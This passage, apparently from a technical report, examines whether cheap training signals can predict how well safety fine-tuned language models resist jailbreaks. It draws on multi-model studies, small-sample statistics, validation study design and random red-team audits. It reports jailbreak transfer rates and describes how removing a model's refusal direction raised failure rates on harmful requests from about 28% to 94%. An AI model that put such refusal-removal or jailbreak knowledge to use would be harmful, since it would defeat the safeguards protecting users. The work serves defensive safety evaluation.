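| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Invented measure that tracks only depth | 0.362 | 0.11 |

The spectral bound depends on how far each layer can stretch its input. In theory a larger bound allows a larger gap, but in these experiments larger bounds went with smaller gaps. A bound can be correct and still rank networks backwards if it is far above the gaps that occur in practice. Sharpness, which measures how easily small changes to the weights raise the training error, did best.

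For the last row, Jiang and colleagues imagined a measure that ranks networks perfectly by depth and at random when their depth is equal. Pooled over all the networks, it scores almost as well as the path norm, and only the comparison within settings shows that it tracks nothing but depth. In safety fine-tuning, the number of training steps could confound a proxy in the same way.

They also ranked the networks by their training settings. When only the dropout rate varied (the fraction of units that training randomly switches off), ranking by that rate gave a correlation of 0.969, compared with 0.148 for the scaled sharpness measure. A team already knows its training settings, so a signal has to add predictive information beyond those settings.

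### Counting wrong signs

An average correlation can hide consistent failures. Suppose a signal moves in the right direction for 19 kinds of training change and in the wrong direction for a twentieth. Its average error rate is only 5%, but it will always mislead a team that makes the twentieth change.

For this reason, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, replaced average correlation with the worst sign error across environments. They defined an environment as two configurations that differ in one setting, such as networks with two and three layers. They trained each configuration with ten random seeds and compared every run of one with every run of the other, which gave 100 pairs. The sign error is the share of pairs in which the measure and the generalization gap move in opposite directions, so random guessing would score 50%.

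Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs. Every measure had at least one environment in which it was wrong for every pair. Judging a measure by its worst environment is a severe standard, since even a good measure is likely to fail in one of hundreds. They used the failures mainly to find out where each measure could be trusted. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, though some failed, mainly on small, shallow networks. None reliably predicted the effect of depth or width.

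Many environments were no use for testing a measure because their two configurations had nearly the same gap. Of 4,000 environments that varied width, only 328 had differences larger than the noise. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded the others, since a measure's prediction can't be checked when the direction of the difference is unknown.

### Measures of adversarial robustness

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, applied this kind of test to robustness. They trained 1,344 image classifiers, varying eight aspects of training, and attacked each with a standard ten-step gradient attack. The outcome to predict was the robust generalisation gap, which is robustness on the training images minus robustness on new images. The gaps ranged from 0 to about 70 percentage points.

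Several measures worked only within certain groups of models. The product of the sizes of a network's weight matrices had a Kendall correlation of 0.18 with the gap over all models, but 0.37 among models with the same architecture. Its typical range was 50 to 100 for one architecture and 140 to 200 for another, so pooling the architectures obscured the relationship. Boundary thickness, the width of the zone between two classes, had a correlation of almost zero overall. It worked well among models trained with the original form of adversarial training, which were the only models earlier researchers had tested it on.

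The more strongly a classifier preferred the correct label on attacked training images, the larger the gap tended to be, with a correlation of 0.79. Developers often try to increase this margin, expecting it to reduce the gap. Measures of flatness, the opposite of sharpness, mostly correlated poorly with the gap.

The most dependable measure was the size of the gradient with respect to the input image. Larger gradients went with smaller gaps, with a correlation of −0.42 over all models and −0.35 among models with similar losses on attacked images. The pattern also held in more than 100 public models, but it often failed in individual comparisons. When models differed only in whether training used one attack step or ten, the average correlation was −0.62. Each correlation in that average compares only two values, so it is either 1 or −1, and larger gradients must have gone with larger gaps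 in about 19% of cases.

A classifier can also have a small gap without being robust. If every attack defeats it, it has no robustness on training images or on new ones, so its gap is zero. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might reveal different relationships. Their study is better evidence about how conditions change a measure's validity than about which measure a safety team should use.

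### 150 identically trained language models

In language models, the pretraining run is another source of variation, which these studies did not isolate. Chang and colleagues trained 150 models from 25 data recipes (ways of choosing and filtering the pretraining text), with three pretraining runs for each recipe and two orders of the fine-tuning examples for each run. They drew 20 responses from every model to each jailbreak prompt and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

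The table compares pairs of models. The middle column gives the correlation between the two models' failure rates across prompts, corrected for sampling noise. The last column gives the share of prompts that break the second model at least 90% of the time, among those that break the first at least 90% of the time.

| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
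|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data recipe, but different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

The best of 91 attack templates stayed the best in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run (95% interval 55% to 79%), but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data (19% to 35%). Changing the data as well lowers the figure only a little further.

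Repeating the pretraining with the same random seed did not reproduce the original model's weaknesses. Chang and colleagues did this twice for one base model, and the resulting correlation was 0.844, much closer to the correlation between separate runs than to the correlation between models sharing a run. Tiny differences in the order of GPU calculations were enough to make the runs diverge. For validation, "the same base model" therefore has to mean the same weights, not just the same training setup.

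Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in average vulnerability (how often a model breaks) to the data recipe (interval 12% to 70%), 32% to the pretraining run (16% to 59%), and 19% to the order of the fine-tuning examples. The intervals are too wide to rank the three sources with confidence.

Their judge missed many refusals, which adds some uncertainty. It put the average failure rate at 52.8%, but an audit with human labels lowered this to 27.8%. The main pattern held in human labels for four models, although the difference between the two kinds of pair was smaller and had a wide interval.

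### What this implies for a signal tested on one base model

A signal could perfectly track the effects of the data recipe and the pretraining run on vulnerability but miss the effect of fine-tuning. Using the estimated shares, it would explain 49% + 32% = 81% of the variance across models, a correlation of magnitude 0.9. Its correlation among checkpoints from one base model would be zero, because they share both the recipe and the run. A strong result across base models therefore doesn't show that a signal can help the team with twenty checkpoints.

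A result from a single base model may not apply to another. Chang and colleagues studied twelve models built from three pretraining runs on the same data, and removed the refusal direction measured at one fixed layer and token position. In the eight models from two of the runs, the failure rate on plain harmful requests rose from about 28% to 94%. In the four models from the third run, it rose only from about 24% to 46%. When they chose the layer and position separately for each model, the rate in those four rose to at least 95%.

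The direction's effect also depended on which pretraining run it came from. For one target model, a direction taken from another model with the same base raised the failure rate as much as the target's own direction did. A direction from a different pretraining run had only 2.5% of that effect, but rotating it to match the target's activations increased this to 79%. A team could reasonably reuse a direction on other checkpoints from the same base model, but should fit it again for a new base model. None of these experiments tested whether a projection onto the direction predicts jailbreak robustness.

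Chang and colleagues did not test whether any training signal predicts robustness. They also held the post-training method constant, so the 19% share does not cover changes to that method, such as a new loss function. They did replace the safety data once, for three base models from one data recipe, and the extra correlation from sharing a pretraining run barely changed (0.178 compared with 0.175). It is unknown whether the pattern holds in models much larger than one billion parameters.

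### Ten models are too few

Suppose a team finds a correlation of 0.9 between a signal and robustness across ten models. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval converts the correlation r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent models. Here z is 1.47 and the standard error is 0.378, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.73 to 2.21. Converted back, the interval for the correlation is 0.62 to 0.98.

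| Independent models | Interval if the observed correlation is 0.5 | Interval if it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

For normally distributed values, a signal with a correlation of 0.62 orders about 71% of pairs correctly, while one near the top of the interval orders over 90% correctly, so ten models are too few to distinguish a mediocre signal from an excellent one.

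Checkpoints from the same run make the problem worse because they resemble each other. Suppose a team takes five checkpoints from each of ten runs, and any two checkpoints from one run have a correlation of 0.9 on the signal and 0.9 on robustness. If the signal and robustness are unrelated, the 50 checkpoints provide about as much information about their relationship as 12 independent models would (50/(1 + 4 × 0.9 × 0.9)).

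With ten models, an irrelevant signal has about a 5% chance of having a correlation with jailbreak robustness beyond ±0.63. A team that tries 40 independent irrelevant signals therefore has an 87% chance of finding at least one correlation this strong.

### Pooling families of models

Adding more models doesn't help if they come from different groups, because pooling groups can create a correlation that no single group has. Pooling can even reverse the true relationship, as in this invented example, where a higher signal is supposed to mean a lower attack success rate (ASR).

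| Family | Signal in its three models | ASR in the same models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 60%, 62%, 64% | +1 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 40%, 42%, 44% | +1 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 20%, 22%, 24% | +1 |
| All nine models | 1 to 9 | 20% to 64% | −0.91 |

The pooled correlation is strong and has the expected sign, but it does not hold within any family. A team that chose the model with the highest signal in any one family would always pick the least robust one. Perhaps family C's developer spends more on safety and also happens to use a training method that raises the signal.

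Schultzberg proposes two checks for product evaluations that would also work here. The first fits the relationship between proxy and outcome separately in each group and tests whether the slopes are equal. The second predicts the results of changes left out of the fitting and tests whether the predictions are right on average. Both checks need enough data in each group, and they can miss a grouping that nobody thought to test. In Schultzberg's simulation, one in five changes came from a hidden group with a weaker relationship, and a rule meant to keep harmful releases to 10% let through 26%.

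### A study that could validate a signal

A suitable study would start with several base models from separate pretraining runs and apply the same training interventions to each. For example, a team could train each of four base models with a standard recipe and with five others that each make one change, such as adding recovery examples, using DPO, changing the amount of safety data, changing the strength of the KL penalty, or fine-tuning on mathematics afterwards. With three random seeds for each combination, this makes 72 models. Comparing each changed recipe with the standard one on the same base model gives 20 environments in Dziugaite and colleagues' sense, each with nine pairs of models.

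Testing a proxy across training runs takes a lot of compute but is feasible. Running Beyer and colleagues' automated red team on 72 models would take roughly 10,400 GPU-hours, at about 144 per model. Fine-tuning the models would add about 2,200 if they were the size of Chang and colleagues' models, which took about 30 GPU-hours each. The total would be about 10% more than the 11,397 GPU-hours Chang and colleagues used for their own project.

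Each recipe needs several seeds because random variation can look like an effect of the recipe. In one check by Chang and colleagues, three models that differed only in the random seed of the DPO stage had refusal rates up to 5.7 percentage points apart on a set of known jailbreaks. Repeating the post-training with identical seeds changed the rate by only 1.6 points. If a recipe tested with one seed appears to raise the refusal rate by 4 points, the difference may be due to chance.

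Before the red team starts, the team should write down its prediction for each signal, including which texts it will use, which layer or token positions it will read, which checkpoint it will measure and which direction counts as safer. Otherwise it can try many versions and report the one that fits the results. Chang and colleagues registered their predictions and reported the ones that failed. For example, they had expected their judge to be right about at least 90% of responses, but it was right about 88% in the audit.

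The team should hold out two of the four base models when choosing and adjusting the signal. Holding out random checkpoints isn't enough, because a flexible predictor can learn to identify a checkpoint's base model and infer its robustness from that model's other descendants. In Chang and colleagues' data, failure rates on 50 random prompts identified which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from 98% of the time. The team should also hold out at least one kind of intervention and entire families of attack, so that the final test resembles predicting how well a model trained with a new recipe will resist a new jailbreak.

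The red team needs to adapt its attacks to each model, since prompts reused from another model are less effective. When Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model, those prompts jailbroke a model from a different run on the same data about 7% less often. The difference was under 1% for a model with the same base. This bias could be mistaken for a real difference in robustness between base models. Every model should also face the same limits on attempts and computation.

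The main result should be the wrong-sign rate for each kind of intervention, with the worst rate reported alongside the average. Environments where the ASR differs by less than the noise can't count toward this rate, but the team should report how many there were. If most differences between late checkpoints are too small to measure, a signal's success on large differences is weak evidence that it is useful there. The team should also correct correlations for measurement noise.

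If a signal has the right sign in all ten environments from the held-out base models, its true wrong-sign rate could still be as high as 26% (a one-sided 95% limit that treats the environments as independent). If it had the right sign in all of 20 environments, the limit would be 14%.

The comparison that matters most is with the refusal rate on plain harmful requests, since it takes minutes to measure and already has some evidence behind it. Suppose a representation score has a correlation of 0.7 with robustness, the refusal rate has one of 0.8, and the two have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Among models with the same refusal rate, the score's remaining correlation with robustness is

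(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.9) / √[(1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.9²)] ≈ −0.08

so the score adds nothing useful, though 0.7 looks respectable on its own. The number of training steps and the recipe's settings should serve as further baselines. To estimate how well any signal could do, the team can split the red-team results in half and see how well one half predicts the other.

Teams tend to red-team only the checkpoints that already look safe, so past red-team results are not a reliable substitute for a new study. Schultzberg shows that this selection can bias the estimate in either direction. In one of his examples, the true squared correlation is 0.6, but the record includes only changes with an above-average proxy score. The standard correction for noise then subtracts more variation than the record contains and gives a squared correlation of 1. Correcting the estimate requires knowing how the changes in the record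 were selected.

### What each level of evidence would justify

The evidence a team needs depends on what happens when the signal is wrong.

| Use of the signal | Evidence needed | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which checkpoints to red-team | Ranks checkpoints from the same base model and a similar recipe better than the refusal rate and step count do | The red team misses a better checkpoint |
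| Triggering an extra red-team evaluation | Catches most known losses of robustness, including some on held-out recipes | A weak checkpoint goes unnoticed, or the red team wastes time |
| Releasing a model without a red-team evaluation | Low wrong-sign rates across many interventions, base models and held-out attacks, including adaptive ones | Users receive a model that is easy to jailbreak |

A few runs on the team's own base model may be enough to test a proxy for choosing checkpoints. The checkpoints tested should be as close in robustness as those the team will have to compare.

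An alarm can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose 5% of checkpoints have lost much of their robustness, and an alarm goes off for 80% of those and 10% of the rest. If the team red-teamed only the checkpoints that set off the alarm, it would test 13.5% of all checkpoints, and about 30% of those tested would be weak. About 1.2% of the untested checkpoints would also be weak. That share would be higher for a kind of damage the team has never seen if the alarm's detection rate were below 80%, and it may be much lower.

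A release decision needs far more data than the 72-model study would provide. In Schultzberg's simulations, a rule designed to keep harmful releases to 5% exceeded that limit in 20% of cases when the team estimated the rule from 100 past changes, and in 6% of cases when the team used 400. The simulations also assume that new changes resemble old ones, which is doubtful for both training recipes and jailbreaks.

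### Random audits

If a team relies on a signal and red-teams only the checkpoints that the signal marks as doubtful, it gets no data on the ones marked as safe, so it can't check whether the signal still works. Schultzberg proves that the failure rate among changes released without a test could then be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the team's data would look the same.

He illustrates the danger with a simulation in which developers begin to make changes that raise the evaluation score without helping users. The share of harmful changes among those released on the score alone then rises from about 6% to 31%, or about six harmful releases per period. A monitor that uses only data from the changes still sent for testing detects the problem in 1.7% of simulations. If the team also tests a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have released on the score alone, the monitor detects the problem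 in 96% of simulations, after a median of 3.5 periods.

For safety fine-tuning, an audit would mean red-teaming a random sample of the checkpoints that the signal cleared. The sample has to be random because testing only suspicious checkpoints would not reveal the failure rate among the rest. The audits should include attacks that have appeared since the team validated the signal. If 10% of cleared checkpoints are weak, ten audits have a 65% chance of finding at least one, and 29 audits have a 95% chance.

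These numbers are realistic for intermediate checkpoints, since a developer may produce hundreds of them, but not for final releases. A company that releases five models a year and audits 40% of them would need more than 14 years to complete 29 audits. Red-teaming all five would add only three evaluations a year.
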